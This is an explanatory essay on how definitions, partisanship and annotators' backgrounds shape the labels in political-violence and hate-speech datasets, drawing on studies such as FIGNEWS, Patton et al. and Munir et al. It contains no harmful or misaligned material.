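Missing reports can bias the count even when coders apply the same rule to both sides. If the army bars journalists from the villages it attacks while the rebels bomb a capital full of journalists, coders will record a larger share of the rebels' killings than of the army's.

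### Who counts as a terrorist

ACLED doesn't use "terrorist" as a type of actor. It classifies groups by their goals and organisation, on the grounds that many kinds of armed group attack civilians at some point. However, ACLED (2025) has since added broader categories that match how people use the data, including "terrorist activity". UCDP's three categories don't include terrorism. Its term "one-sided violence" covers massacres by both governments and rebels.

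Official definitions usually have a narrower purpose, and they differ from one another. The US State Department's annual reports use a definition of terrorism from American law: premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatants by subnational groups or clandestine agents. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 doesn't require the victims to be noncombatants, and it can cover serious damage to property. If rebels ambush an army patrol to force a change of government, the attack could be terrorism under the British definition but not under the American one.

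Many research datasets define terrorism as violence by non-state attackers, which excludes government air strikes. One practical reason is that scholars may want to study small clandestine groups separately from armies.

If annotators were left to decide what "terrorism" means, other influences would affect their labels. In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Connor Huff and Joshua Kertzer showed Americans descriptions of violent incidents with randomly varied details. People were more likely to call an incident terrorism when the violence was more severe, as most scholars would expect. Their answers also depended on the motive attributed to the attacker and on the attacker's social group.

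Most definitions of political violence include motive, so coders can't easily be told to ignore it, as they can with the attacker's religion or ethnicity. They usually learn about motive from the same news reports that shape public opinion.

### Counting attacks by left and right

In 2025 gunmen killed Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, and Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. Americans have since argued about whether the left or the right commits more political violence, and each side can cite a count that supports its view.

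Anyone who wants separate totals for left-wing and right-wing violence has to add their own rules to the UCDP and ACLED codebooks. UCDP excludes lone gunmen who act for no organised group. ACLED sorts actors into eight types, such as state forces, rebel groups and rioters, and none of these is "left-wing" or "right-wing".

A hypothetical year shows how much those rules matter. Suppose a left-wing gunman kills one official and a right-wing gunman kills four worshippers. Left-wing activists burn three empty buildings, and police stop two bomb plots by right-wing groups. Everyone agrees on these facts and on every attacker's politics.

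| What the dataset counts | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 4 |
| Deadly attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Deadly attacks and foiled plots | 1 | 3 |
| Deadly attacks and arson | 4 | 1 |
| Deadly attacks, foiled plots and arson | 4 | 3 |

The counting rule in each row has a reasonable defence. Counting deaths reflects the harm done, but a single massacre can outweigh everything else that year. Foiled plots are evidence of what people intended, but their number also depends on whom the police are watching. Including arson captures intimidation that kills nobody, but it counts a burnt office alongside a murder. If the two sides were swapped, the same rules would favour the other party.

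Real attackers can be hard to classify as left-wing or right-wing. If a member of a white supremacist prison gang kills a man over a drug debt, a rule based on membership counts the murder as right-wing, while a rule based on motive leaves it out. An attack on Jewish people by someone angry about the war in Gaza might count as left-wing, or it might belong in a separate category. Some attackers leave writings that borrow from both sides, and others die without explaining their motives. When a year has only a few deadly attacks, reclassifying one can change which side has the higher count.

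Two coders who applied the same definition from the table would agree on every incident, giving a kappa of 1. Another pair using a different definition would also agree perfectly, but could find a different party more violent. A Democrat and a Republican could both follow either definition faithfully, and their agreement would give neither of them a reason to accept that definition.

As with hate speech, dataset makers can let readers decide part of what counts as political violence by recording deaths, property damage, plots and evidence of motive in separate columns. UCDP does something similar for Mexico with its column for victims of unknown status.

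## How partisanship and side-taking affect labels of political conflict

A Democrat and a Republican could accept the same definition of political violence but apply it differently to the same text because of their loyalties. Researchers have looked for such effects in labels for party statements, political photographs and posts about the war in Gaza. The size of the effects they found depends a good deal on what they asked annotators to judge.

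### What a party said and what people assume it meant

In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked about 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States to judge short statements by political parties. Participants could answer that the party was in favour of something, was against it or had taken no stance, or that they didn't know.

The researchers randomly varied how explicit the statements were and whether they named a party. Some participants read an explicit sentence, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". Others read an "underspecified" one, which raised the subject without taking a position, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". For some participants, the researchers replaced the party's name with "X". The other sentences were about taxes, emissions and foreign policy.

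The researchers measured partisanship as the distance between each participant's position and the party's on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. Distance had almost no effect on correct answers overall, although the researchers expected people to misread their opponents and so make more mistakes as it grew. In the Netherlands, each extra point raised the chance of a correct answer by 0.002, so even ten points would add only 2 percentage points. That estimate was borderline significant and in the opposite direction from the one expected. Three other measures, including whether participants had voted for the party, also showed no sign of ideological bias.

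Participants of all political views nearly always understood the explicit sentences. By the researchers' strict standard, the right answer for the underspecified sentences was "no stance", but most participants named a stance, usually "against".

Ideology had some influence here, but it was inconsistent. Dutch participants far from the party gave the strictly correct answer about 40 per cent of the time, and those close to it about 30 per cent. In the United States, under a more lenient standard that accepted "in favour" or "against" for most of the underspecified sentences, accuracy fell by about 5 points as distance from the party increased. A team that wanted to correct for ideology would therefore first have to measure its effect on its own annotators and texts.

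The people who named a stance may not have been wrong. Readers who follow American politics will guess that Republicans who mention immigrants crossing the border want less immigration. That is probably true of the party, even though the sentence doesn't say so. Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing a standard to fit the purpose. Researchers comparing the politics of newspapers need a fixed definition and trained annotators, while those studying how news affects voters need to know what different readers took it to mean.

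The result is more worrying if underspecified sentences are common. The researchers assume they are the norm in political news, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how common they are.

### Hiding the party's name

The idea of hiding the party comes from earlier evidence that party names can influence coders. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements each about immigration, with party names attached at random. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream parties made no difference. The name of the populist radical right also had an effect, but accounts of its direction conflict. According to the abstract, it made coders less likely to choose the anti-immigration category, while van der Velden and colleagues describe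 the opposite. Coders seemed to rely on the names when a statement was ambiguous.

A coder doesn't have to support any party to be swayed in this way. Coders who vote for different parties may all expect the Greens to welcome immigrants, so they will make the same mistake and agree with one another. (*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) tests whether party names sway language models too.)

In the newer experiment, hiding the party's name did not change the relationship between ideology and correct answers in either country, unsurprisingly, since there was hardly any relationship to begin with. But it did help participants in general with underspecified sentences. When they could see the name, they were 45 percentage points less likely to be right about an underspecified sentence than about an explicit one. Hiding the name reduced that gap to 30 points. It had a smaller effect on the share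 of people who read a stance into an underspecified sentence, which fell from 85 to 80 per cent.

This benefit comes from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had registered a plan only for the Dutch study and the strict standard, and later added the American study, the lenient standard, the separate analyses of each topic and the alternative measures of ideology. The results for immigration are also hard to reconcile. In one analysis, hiding the party made people more likely to read a stance into a sentence, yet the one underspecified sentence that people mostly read as taking no stance was about immigration, with the party hidden.

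A conflict dataset could borrow the method by replacing the names of armed groups with letters. A coder could then judge whether "Group A" had targeted civilians without knowing which army it was. However, someone still has to record who Group A is, and details such as fighter jets can reveal its identity. Some rules also depend on the actor. An ACLED coder can't apply the rule that gang members are always armed unless she knows that the dead man belonged to a gang. As one solution, one person could record the actors from the original report while another uses a version without names to code everything that doesn't depend on who the actors are.

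### Democrats and Republicans looking at the same photograph

The task in the stance experiment was to report someone else's opinion. Labels for political images often record the annotator's own reaction instead, and party differences are much easier to find in those labels.

Webb Williams, Casas and colleagues (2025), in *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue*, studied labels for American images and Dutch texts. The labels differed significantly by annotators' gender and political identity on a range of tasks. Such differences can affect a study's conclusions. Sirotkina reports that the results of an analysis of protest mobilisation changed depending on whether Democrats or Republicans, or men or women, supplied the labels.

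Webb Williams and colleagues consider three remedies. A team can adjust labels for the annotator's identity, weight them to match the population it wants to describe, or model each group separately, as perspectivists do. To see what weighting does, suppose that 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans say whether a photograph makes them angry, and that 20 per cent of the Democrats and 60 per cent of the Republicans say yes. The unweighted share is:

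0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32 per cent

If the two parties are equally large in the population, the weighted share is:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 per cent

The second figure is a better estimate of how that population would react, but it isn't a more neutral description of the photograph, because a different population would give a different figure. Weighting the labels for a single image also requires annotators from both parties, and the American image dataset has only one to three per image.

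Sirotkina collected far more ratings per image. Her main dataset has about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults, with a median of about 65 raters per image. The images concern immigration, guns, abortion, LGBT+ rights and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Raters used a seven-point attitude scale.

With that many ratings, she could check whether the gap between two groups is stable. She split each party's respondents into two random halves and, in each half, calculated the gap between the average Democratic and Republican ratings of each image. If the parties really disagree more about some images than others, each image's gap should be similar in both halves. The correlation between the halves, known as split-half reliability, was 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender.

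These figures describe gaps calculated from half the respondents. The usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives 0.85, 0.43 and 0.33 for the full sample. The age and gender gaps are therefore less noisy than they first appear, but still far noisier than the party gap. Part of the difference between party and age is due to sample size, because an image might have about thirty respondents from each party but only seven to ten in each age group. Sample size is unlikely to explain the low figure for gender, since the groups of men and women should each have been about as large as the party groups.

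The direction of the gender gap also depended on the subject. Women rated 76 per cent of the gun images more favourably than men did, while men rated 78 per cent of the LGBT+ images more favourably than women did.

Annotators with weak party ties may differ much less. Sirotkina trained classifiers to predict from an image alone whether two groups would rate it differently. For strong Democrats and strong Republicans, the classifier was right at least 74 per cent of the time, both on images that divided the groups and on images that didn't. For weak partisans, it was right only 54 per cent of the time on the harder of these two kinds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weak partisans may react alike, or there may have been too few of them for the classifier to learn from.

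In most of the political comparisons, being Republican or conservative predicted more favourable ratings of one January 6 image and less favourable ratings of an image of an LGBT+ rally. These ratings measure approval, and people who feel differently about a photograph may still agree about what the people in it are doing.

### Violence in protest photographs

That distinction matters for a widely used kind of label. In 2017, Donghyeon Won, Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld and Jungseock Joo published a dataset of protest photographs with violence scores. Their annotators compared two photographs at a time, and a statistical model turned these comparisons into a score for each photograph. Photographs with fire or police tended to score higher, and those with protest signs tended to score lower. The team treated the scores as properties of the photographs and did not record the annotators' demographics.

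Sirotkina used her classifier to predict which political groups would view each of 2,343 of these photographs more favourably. The classifier tended to predict greater appeal to Republicans, relative to Democrats, for photographs with higher violence scores (a correlation of 0.42).

The correlation is too weak a basis for her conclusion that perceived violence in protest images is not politically neutral. Democrats and Republicans might agree exactly about which photographs are most violent and differ only in whether they sympathise with the police in them. She acknowledges that the data can't show whether the two parties would give different violence scores, because nobody knows the politics of the people who gave the original scores. Asking annotators from both parties to compare the same pairs of photographs would answer the question directly.

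### Sixteen teams and the war in Gaza

FIGNEWS 2024 was a competition to label news about the war in Gaza. Its name is short for "Framing the Israel War on Gaza News", a title that people who call it the Israel–Hamas war would dispute. The organisers, Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, gathered 15,000 popular Facebook posts in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi from the first four months of the war (*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, 2024). Sixteen teams wrote their own guidelines and labelled posts for bias. The seven possible labels included "unbiased", "biased against Palestine" and "biased against Israel".

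Agreement was generally low, with an average kappa of 0.445 between members of the same team and 0.219 between members of different teams. But some posts caused little disagreement. For example, 15 of the 16 teams saw no bias in a report that pro-Palestinian protesters had marched in New York to call for a ceasefire.

Shared guidelines may not be the only reason agreement was higher within teams. Teammates had also chosen to work together, many of them discussed difficult posts, and they may have had similar views of the war from the start. Two teammates who both called a post biased against Israel could have been following the same rule or expressing the same opinion. The same problem affects *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), in which three researchers labelled FIGNEWS posts using one guideline and meeting weekly, and reached a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68.

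The organisers could have separated the two explanations by making teams exchange guidelines. The better explanation would be the rules if a team's labels changed to match those of the team that wrote its new guidelines, and shared views if its labels stayed much the same.

Three of the teams show how far the results could diverge:

| Team | Biased against Palestine | Biased against Israel | Kappa within team | Kappa with other teams |
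|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareti and colleagues | 3% | 11% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Duaibes and colleagues | 27% | 3% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Khatib and colleagues | 42% | 5% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Pareti, Heierli and colleagues (*Bias Bluff Busters at FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task*, 2024) were four women with degrees in linguistics or computational linguistics who lived in Western Europe. Three had no links to the conflict, and the fourth was of Jewish ethnicity. *Sina at FigNews 2024* (Duaibes, Jaber and colleagues, 2024) relied on ten law students from Birzeit University in the West Bank, all native Arabic speakers. *GroningenAnnotatesGaza at the FIGNEWS 2024 Shared Task* (Khatib, Gemelli and colleagues, 2024) used detailed prescriptive guidelines, which the team refined by discussing borderline cases.

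The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the Birzeit team labelled many more posts and the Groningen team apparently left unclear posts out of its total. Even so, nationality doesn't neatly explain the pattern. Teams based in Western Europe reported both the lowest and the highest share of posts "biased against Palestine", and the Palestinian team's share fell in between.

Much of the difference probably comes from a rule set by Pareti and colleagues, who distinguished Hamas from Palestine and counted hostility to Hamas as bias against "others". Fourteen of the 16 teams found bias against Palestine in a French post that accused Hamas of hiding among civilians and said that the war was not against the people of Gaza. Under the rule, that post would apparently count as biased against "others" instead. Pareti and colleagues also had ChatGPT label their 1,800 main posts without telling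 it about the rule. ChatGPT labelled 788 as biased against Palestine because it treated Hamas as Palestine, while the human annotators gave only 47 that label.

The rule is defensible because Hamas is one organisation and many Palestinians oppose it. A critic could object that Hamas governed Gaza and fought Israel in the war, yet the same guidelines treated hostility to the Israeli army as hostility to Israel. A defender might reply that an army belongs to its state in a way that Hamas doesn't belong to the Palestinian people, and that the guidelines also distinguished Israel from its prime minister and political parties. Pareti and colleagues say that their definitions might reflect their own bias.

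The Birzeit team had rules of its own that mattered. For example, a post that quoted a biased statement without comment counted as unbiased. Its members agreed with each other more than most teams did, but had the second-lowest agreement with other teams. (Duaibes and colleagues give their internal kappa as 0.81, but the kappas they list for pairs of annotators average about 0.63, close to the organisers' figure of 0.61.)

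The annotators were not representative of people with views on the war. Of the 85 who labelled bias, 43 were native speakers of Arabic and 21 of Urdu, and nobody gave Hebrew as their native language. The largest groups came from South Asia (24), the Levant (19), North Africa (16) and Western Europe (11). Most were women, more than half were aged 18 to 24, and 51 worked or studied in engineering and technology. The organisers acknowledge that some groups were heavily over-represented and that preconceptions about the war may have influenced who took part.

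We therefore can't tell from FIGNEWS how a team of Hebrew speakers would have labelled the posts, though none of this shows that the labels are wrong. About 52 per cent of the labels on Hebrew posts were "biased against Palestine", compared with about 23 per cent for the other four languages. Zaghouani and colleagues say this is to be expected from the media of a country at war, but that knowing a post was in Hebrew might also have influenced the annotators. They suggest showing only translations in future, so that annotators can't tell a post's original language.

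### Expert coders

Many political datasets rely on experts instead of crowd workers or students. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), for example, has had more than 3,000 experts rate countries on matters such as the harassment of journalists. *What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019) tested which experts gave the most reliable ratings on six randomly chosen V-Dem questions. Its model, like the Rasch models, allows for some people being stricter than others. An expert counted as reliable if, after this adjustment, her ratings were close to those of other experts on the same country.

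Most of the experts' characteristics, including gender, age and type of employer, predicted reliability weakly or inconsistently. Experts who varied their ratings more were more reliable on all six questions. Confident experts were also usually more reliable. Experts who called Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic tended to be less reliable.

This is reassuring about gender but is little evidence about partisanship, because Marquardt and colleagues did not test the experts' ideology and measured reliability by agreement with other experts. If nearly all the experts on a country opposed its government, one who supported it could look unreliable even when she was right.

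### Factual, evaluative and ambiguous items

For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about Covid-19 vaccination. Party affiliation significantly affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the researchers considered a subjective task. It had no significant effect on a more factual label about vaccination or on their judgments of whether a comment expressed regret.

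Even on the subjective label, Democrats agreed with Republicans about as much as with independents (kappa was 0.51 for both pairs). The factual label had the lowest overall agreement, at 0.43. Partisanship was therefore not the main source of disagreement on either label.

The divide was clearer in *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), where annotators judged whether comments on LGBTQ+ news were positive or negative towards that community. Democrats and independents agreed more with each other than either group did with Republicans, although they all had the same guidelines.

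When a message is ambiguous, even a seemingly factual label can depend on the annotator's assumptions. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) labelled 736 messages as pro-Israel, pro-Palestine or neutral, with no second annotator to check the labels. The hardest messages to label quoted opponents, hinted at a view or mixed factual reporting with implicit framing. An annotator's sympathies could most easily affect the labels of these messages, and a single set of labels can't show whether they did. A second opinion doesn't remove the problem entirely. *StanceNakba Shared Task* (2026), which also concerns views of Israel and Palestine, trained annotators with standard definitions and adjudicated their disagreements, but still warns of residual bias.

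None of these studies had supporters of rival armies code the same killings, so applying the results to event datasets involves some guesswork. If a newspaper reports that the gunmen who attacked a market "came down from the hills", where the rebels have their camps, coders who sympathise with different sides will probably record the same date and death toll. They are more likely to disagree about whether the report identifies the attackers and whether to call the killing terrorism.

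## Whether lived experience or closeness to a conflict makes labels better

A coder who grew up in the area might know that smugglers use the same hills as the rebels, so gunmen who "came down from the hills" could belong to either group. A coder from abroad would probably take them for rebels. But a local coder whose cousin was killed by the rebels may be quick to blame them. Hate speech annotators can be similarly close to their material if they belong to the group a post attacks.

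### What "better" could mean

If people don't agree on the right label for a post, it's unclear what makes one annotator's labels better than another's. One annotator might understand more of the slang and allusions, or know more local facts. She might predict more accurately which posts will harm the people they are about. Or her labels might represent those people's views more fairly.

Researchers can test whether annotators understand coded references and know the relevant facts, because they can usually find out what a gesture means in a neighbourhood or whether a party is legal. They could also test annotators' predictions of harm by asking the people a post attacks how it affected them, or by checking whether violence followed, though violence is so rare that the second test would need a great many posts. They could use a survey to check whether annotators' labels match the views of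 the group they come from. But no experiment can show how much weight those views deserve, so standpoint theorists' claim that targets of hate know more about it is only partly testable.

An annotator can also be better in one respect and worse in another. Someone who flags every photograph of a gang sign as a threat will miss very few real threats, but will also flag teenagers who were only showing off.

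### Gang signs and party names

*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison of local and outside annotators in Chicago. Four people labelled 1,851 tweets with pictures from the online network of a teenage gang member who died in 2014. Two were residents recommended by a local violence prevention organisation, including one of its outreach workers. The other two were social work students, who first studied the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter users from the dataset and practised on 100 posts. The researchers gave the residents no definitions because they wanted to learn how the residents would define the labels.

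The two residents labelled 13 and 20 per cent of the tweets as aggression, and the two students labelled 3 and 5 per cent. In 95 per cent of the cases where the pairs disagreed about aggression, the residents were the ones who saw it. The pairs labelled loss (such as grief for a friend) and substance use at much more similar rates.

Interviews with the residents explained part of the gap. They knew that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to it, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. Hand gestures made no significant difference to whether the students saw aggression. The residents also recognised a handmade card as one sent from prison, and identified dead local rappers in a drawing. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more students would probably not have helped, because none of them would have known what the gestures meant.

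But the residents may also have had a lower threshold for labelling a post as aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat could lead to the death of somebody the residents knew, while the students may have played down aggression to avoid stereotyping young Black people. False alarms can also do harm. The paper mentions a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime.

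Nobody checked whether fights followed the tweets that the residents called aggressive. So the study is good evidence that residents can decode more than trained outsiders, but it doesn't show that 13 or 20 per cent was closer to the truth than 3 or 5. With only two people in each group, some of the difference could also come from the individuals. The residents disagreed with each other about aggression on 13 per cent of the tweets, and admitted that they had sometimes selected a label by accident.

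Local knowledge is easier to assess when the question has a definite answer. In *Press Release by the Oromo Liberation Front* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered two Facebook posts that Meta had wrongly removed. Meta had mistaken the Front, an Ethiopian party, for a violent organisation with a similar name. Both posts shared a press release announcing that the party had got its head office back. The Front once fought the government, but Ethiopia took it off its terrorist list in 2018, and an armed faction that refused to disarm then broke away.

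Anyone who follows Oromo politics could have corrected this mistake, whether they supported the party or hated it. It is unclear from the decision whether a moderator or a program made the mistake. If a moderator did, a line in the guidelines could have prevented it.

### Having experience and having it in mind

Munir and colleagues tried to separate the effect of having relevant experience from the effect of thinking about it while labelling. They recruited 104 annotators in the United States and Canada and gave each ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. According to their recruitment forms, 52 annotators had relevant experience, such as having migrated, and 52 did not. Within each group, some annotators had a guided conversation about their lives before labelling (60 in total) and the others labelled the posts without one (44).

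None of the 30 posts contained slurs or open threats. One read, "Demographic change at this pace isn't natural. Someone is choosing this." Some people would take this as a complaint about government policy, while others would recognise the conspiracy theory that a hidden elite is replacing white people with immigrants.

The conversation started with a short story, which for the religion posts was about a bakery that faces a boycott after celebrating a minority's holiday. A chatbot then asked a few questions about the annotator's own life and turned the answers into a first-person account, which the annotator could reread while labelling. The comparison group heard nothing about lived experience beforehand. Everyone rated the harm in each post from 1 to 5, explained the rating, and said how relevant their own identity or experience felt.

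Annotators with relevant experience rated the posts as more relevant to themselves (3.38 out of 5, against 2.97 for the others), but their harm ratings were not significantly different (averages of about 3.04 and 2.91, as implied by the paper's figures). This is a little surprising, because the researchers chose posts on which experience ought to matter. The forms may have measured experience too crudely, since every woman was counted as having relevant experience for the gender posts. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference.

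The guided conversation had a clearer effect. The average harm rating was 3.12 with it and 2.78 without it, and 17.3 per cent of ratings were "clearly harmful" with it, compared with 9.5 per cent without it.

The conversation also made the ratings more varied. Munir and colleagues measured this with entropy, which for five options runs from 0 bits, when everyone chooses the same one, to 2.32 bits, when each option gets a fifth of the ratings. Average entropy was 2.05 bits with the conversation and 1.88 without it. Agreement was close to chance in both groups. Alpha was 0.07 with the conversation and 0.11 without it, though on the immigration posts alone, agreement was slightly higher with the conversation.

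Group sizes account for a little of the difference in entropy. Small samples tend to understate entropy, and each of the ten immigration posts had 36 raters who saw the conversation but only 20 who didn't. By a standard approximation, this would add about 0.06 bits to the gap on those posts, or 0.02 bits to the average over all 30, compared with a reported gap of 0.17 bits.

A bigger worry, which Munir and colleagues raise themselves, is that annotators may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just talked about discrimination with a chatbot could easily conclude that she is supposed to find the next ten posts harmful. The researchers' main argument against this is that the ratings spread out instead of converging. That isn't decisive, because some people take hints more readily than others, which would also spread the ratings out.

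The gender posts are better evidence that something other than guessing what researchers wanted affected the ratings. Their average harm rating was about the same with the conversation (2.88) as without it (2.94), but entropy was higher with it (2.11 bits against 1.74). The conversation apparently made some annotators harsher and others more lenient, which we would not expect if they were all trying to please researchers who wanted high ratings. However, there were only six of these posts, with 12 raters in each group. On the religion posts, average harm was much higher with the conversation (3.33 against 2.53), so guessing remains a possible explanation there.

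The conversation also changed the reasons people gave. In a sample of 240 explanations, 51 per cent of those written after a conversation cited a personal episode, membership of a group or a familiar pattern of rhetoric, compared with 21 per cent of the others. These reasons did not always lead to higher ratings. Several annotators argued that a post was harmless because they had never come across the rhetoric it supposedly echoed. This is a poor argument if the purpose is to decode allusions, because someone who missed an allusion would also find the rhetoric unfamiliar.

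Some of the "experience" may have come from the chatbot. When the researchers compared 12 of its accounts with the conversations, five contained at least one change that the conversation didn't support. Two of the 12 annotators also ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't mean the labels were better. The conversation may have helped annotators notice insinuations, or recalling bad experiences may have made innocent remarks look sinister. The researchers wrote the posts themselves, so there were no real targets to ask about harm.

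In reflexive annotating, which Arzberger and colleagues tested on crowd workers, annotators reflect while they label instead of beforehand. The workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and noted which parts of their identity had influenced them. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair" and then noticed that it excluded fluently bilingual people because it required native English speakers. Others wrote that they tended to overlook the needs of disabled people or found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

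Two people could react very differently to the same phrase. One Black woman liked a skincare advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" because she was unhappy with her skin, while a white woman took it to mean she wasn't pretty enough. Workers' tags also didn't always match their reasoning. One worker criticised the advertisement mainly for excluding people on low incomes but tagged it "gender". Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study shows that reflection can change a judgement, but not how often. They also asked about fairness, and people might reflect differently on hate speech.

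### Disagreement among people with the same background

The low agreement about reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* is evidence that members of a targeted group don't share one understanding of the posts about them, so a project may not be able to recruit a few members and trust their labels. The study's 21 annotators judged 100 posts for each of three slurs. They agreed somewhat better on whether a slur was derogatory (alpha between 0.19 and 0.33) than on whether it was an example of reclaiming (0.05 to 0.18).

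Some of the disagreement came from gaps in knowledge. One reader connected a post about wanting a "lemonade moment" with Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another found it meaningless. Other disagreements came from different personal boundaries. One trans interviewee thought the f-slur belonged mainly to gay men and so was not theirs to reclaim.

The annotators also didn't know who had written the posts, which matters for a reclaimed slur. The researchers asked them to judge each post twice, first as if the writer belonged to the group and then as if the writer were an outsider. For the n-word, alpha on whether to report a post was 0.17 when the writer was assumed to be a member and −0.06 when the writer was assumed to be an outsider. The second figure may be low only because nearly everybody would report nearly every such post, since alpha falls when one answer is rare.

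Nobody outside the targeted communities labelled the posts, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have done better, worse or about the same.

Discussion can raise agreement a lot. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, labelled sentences about autism over several rounds and discussed their disagreements after each one. Agreement rose from −0.3, which is worse than chance, to 0.2 in the second round and later to a moderate level. The annotators began with separate labels for implicit and explicit ableism (prejudice against disabled people) and came to prefer a simple choice between "anti-autistic" and not. The researchers converted all the labels to that simple choice before comparing rounds, so having fewer categories doesn't by itself explain the improvement. But the sentences changed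 from round to round, and some batches may have been easier to label.

It is less clear that the annotators were getting closer to the truth. After a discussion, one annotator changed her label for a clinical sentence about "atypical" responses in autistic children from implicitly ableist to explicitly ableist. She may have learned how the word implies that autistic people are defective, but many clinicians would say that she had adopted a particular view of autism. The annotators also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they labelled in a group, which suggests some social pressure. Rizvi and colleagues did not compare the neurodivergent annotators with the other two.

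Annotators may also be biased against their own group. In *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (Rifat, Safir and colleagues, 2024), three Hindu and three Muslim computer science students from Bangladesh discussed how they had labelled 6,046 YouTube comments about religious violence in South Asia. The Muslim annotators had given higher violence scores than the Hindu annotators to some comments that seemed offensive to Hindus. Rifat and colleagues think the Muslim annotators may have been overcompensating, but don't say how many comments were affected.

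If Muslim annotators can be especially strict about attacks on Hindus, recruiting equal numbers from the two religions doesn't guarantee that opposite biases will cancel out. Three such Muslims would push the labels towards greater severity, as would three Hindus who feel those attacks personally. The two groups would balance only if the Hindus were equally strict about attacks on Muslims.

The project leaders had hidden the videos that the comments came from, hoping to reduce bias. This removed useful context, and the annotators still drew on their own lives. One Hindu annotator recognised an incident in which someone had found a Quran at a Hindu place of worship, and "felt horrible" reading what people wrote about Hindus afterwards. A Muslim woman gave a high violence score to a comment telling a female journalist to wear a hijab, explaining that what she wore was her own right.

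Belonging to a religion also didn't make the students experts on it. They searched the web for Islamic terms they didn't know, and the project consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholars. The students interpreted comments such as "May Allah destroy them" differently. A scholar might have helped by explaining how people use that prayer, but the project would still have had to decide whether a curse counts as violence.

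Rifat and colleagues would like religious knowledge to play a larger part in such projects. In *First Ask Then Act (FATA)*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that hate speech researchers run focus groups and surveys with the targeted communities before collecting posts or writing the labels. This would reveal disagreements within a community while the codebook is still easy to change. The proposal has not yet been tested in an experiment, and Ferrando and colleagues concede that researchers might unintentionally pick an unrepresentative focus group.

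### Moderators from a country at war

In January 2022 a Facebook moderator in Nairobi opened a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia, his home country, and saw that the victims were people he had grown up with. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) calls him Wabe to protect him. He worked for Sama, a Facebook contractor, and had about a minute to decide whether each item broke the rules. When he asked for a five-minute break, his supervisor refused.

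Someone who recognises the victims of a massacre may also know which village they came from and who had threatened them. An event dataset could use that information, but a moderator who has to choose between "remove" and "keep" has nowhere to record it. Sometimes the rules also prevent moderators from acting on what they know. In an affidavit from a lawsuit by 185 former moderators in Kenya, an expert who supervised moderators said she repeatedly had to review hateful posts about Ethiopia that she could not take down because they didn't technically break Meta's policies (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2024).

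Another lawsuit concerns a killing that followed dangerous posts left up on Facebook. In 2021 users identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was at war with the government. They called him a "snake", and some urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son is suing Meta, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful content. The case was due back in Kenya's High Court on 12 November, as Gathimba reported in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026).

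A moderator from another continent might see "snake" as a common insult, while an Ethiopian moderator would be more likely to realise how much danger a Tigrayan man was in once strangers knew his name. Local moderators may therefore be better at predicting harm, but one case can't show how much better. To measure that, researchers would also have to count the posts that local moderators thought dangerous but that led to no harm.

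### Local knowledge, loyalty and fear

Greater accuracy doesn't always make a dataset more neutral. Suppose the army and the rebels each carried out 50 killings. A coder from abroad can identify the attackers in 60 per cent of each side's killings. A local coder who sympathises with the rebels identifies the attackers in 90 per cent of the army's killings but only 50 per cent of the rebels', because she demands more evidence before blaming the rebels. Both coders record the remaining attackers as "unidentified gunmen".

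| | Army | Rebels | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual killings | 50 | 50 | |
| Coder from abroad | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Local coder | 45 | 25 | 70 |

The local coder identifies more of the attackers correctly, but her data wrongly suggest that the army killed almost twice as many people as the rebels. The foreign coder misses more attackers but still gets the ratio right. The local coder's data would be more useful to a prosecutor looking for evidence against particular units, and the foreign coder's to a journalist comparing the two sides.

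A second local coder with the opposite sympathies could help if each has to show the other the evidence for every name. If the second coder's figures mirrored the first's and each accepted the other's evidence, together they could identify at least 90 of the 100 killings. But they might instead accuse each other's side and settle nothing.

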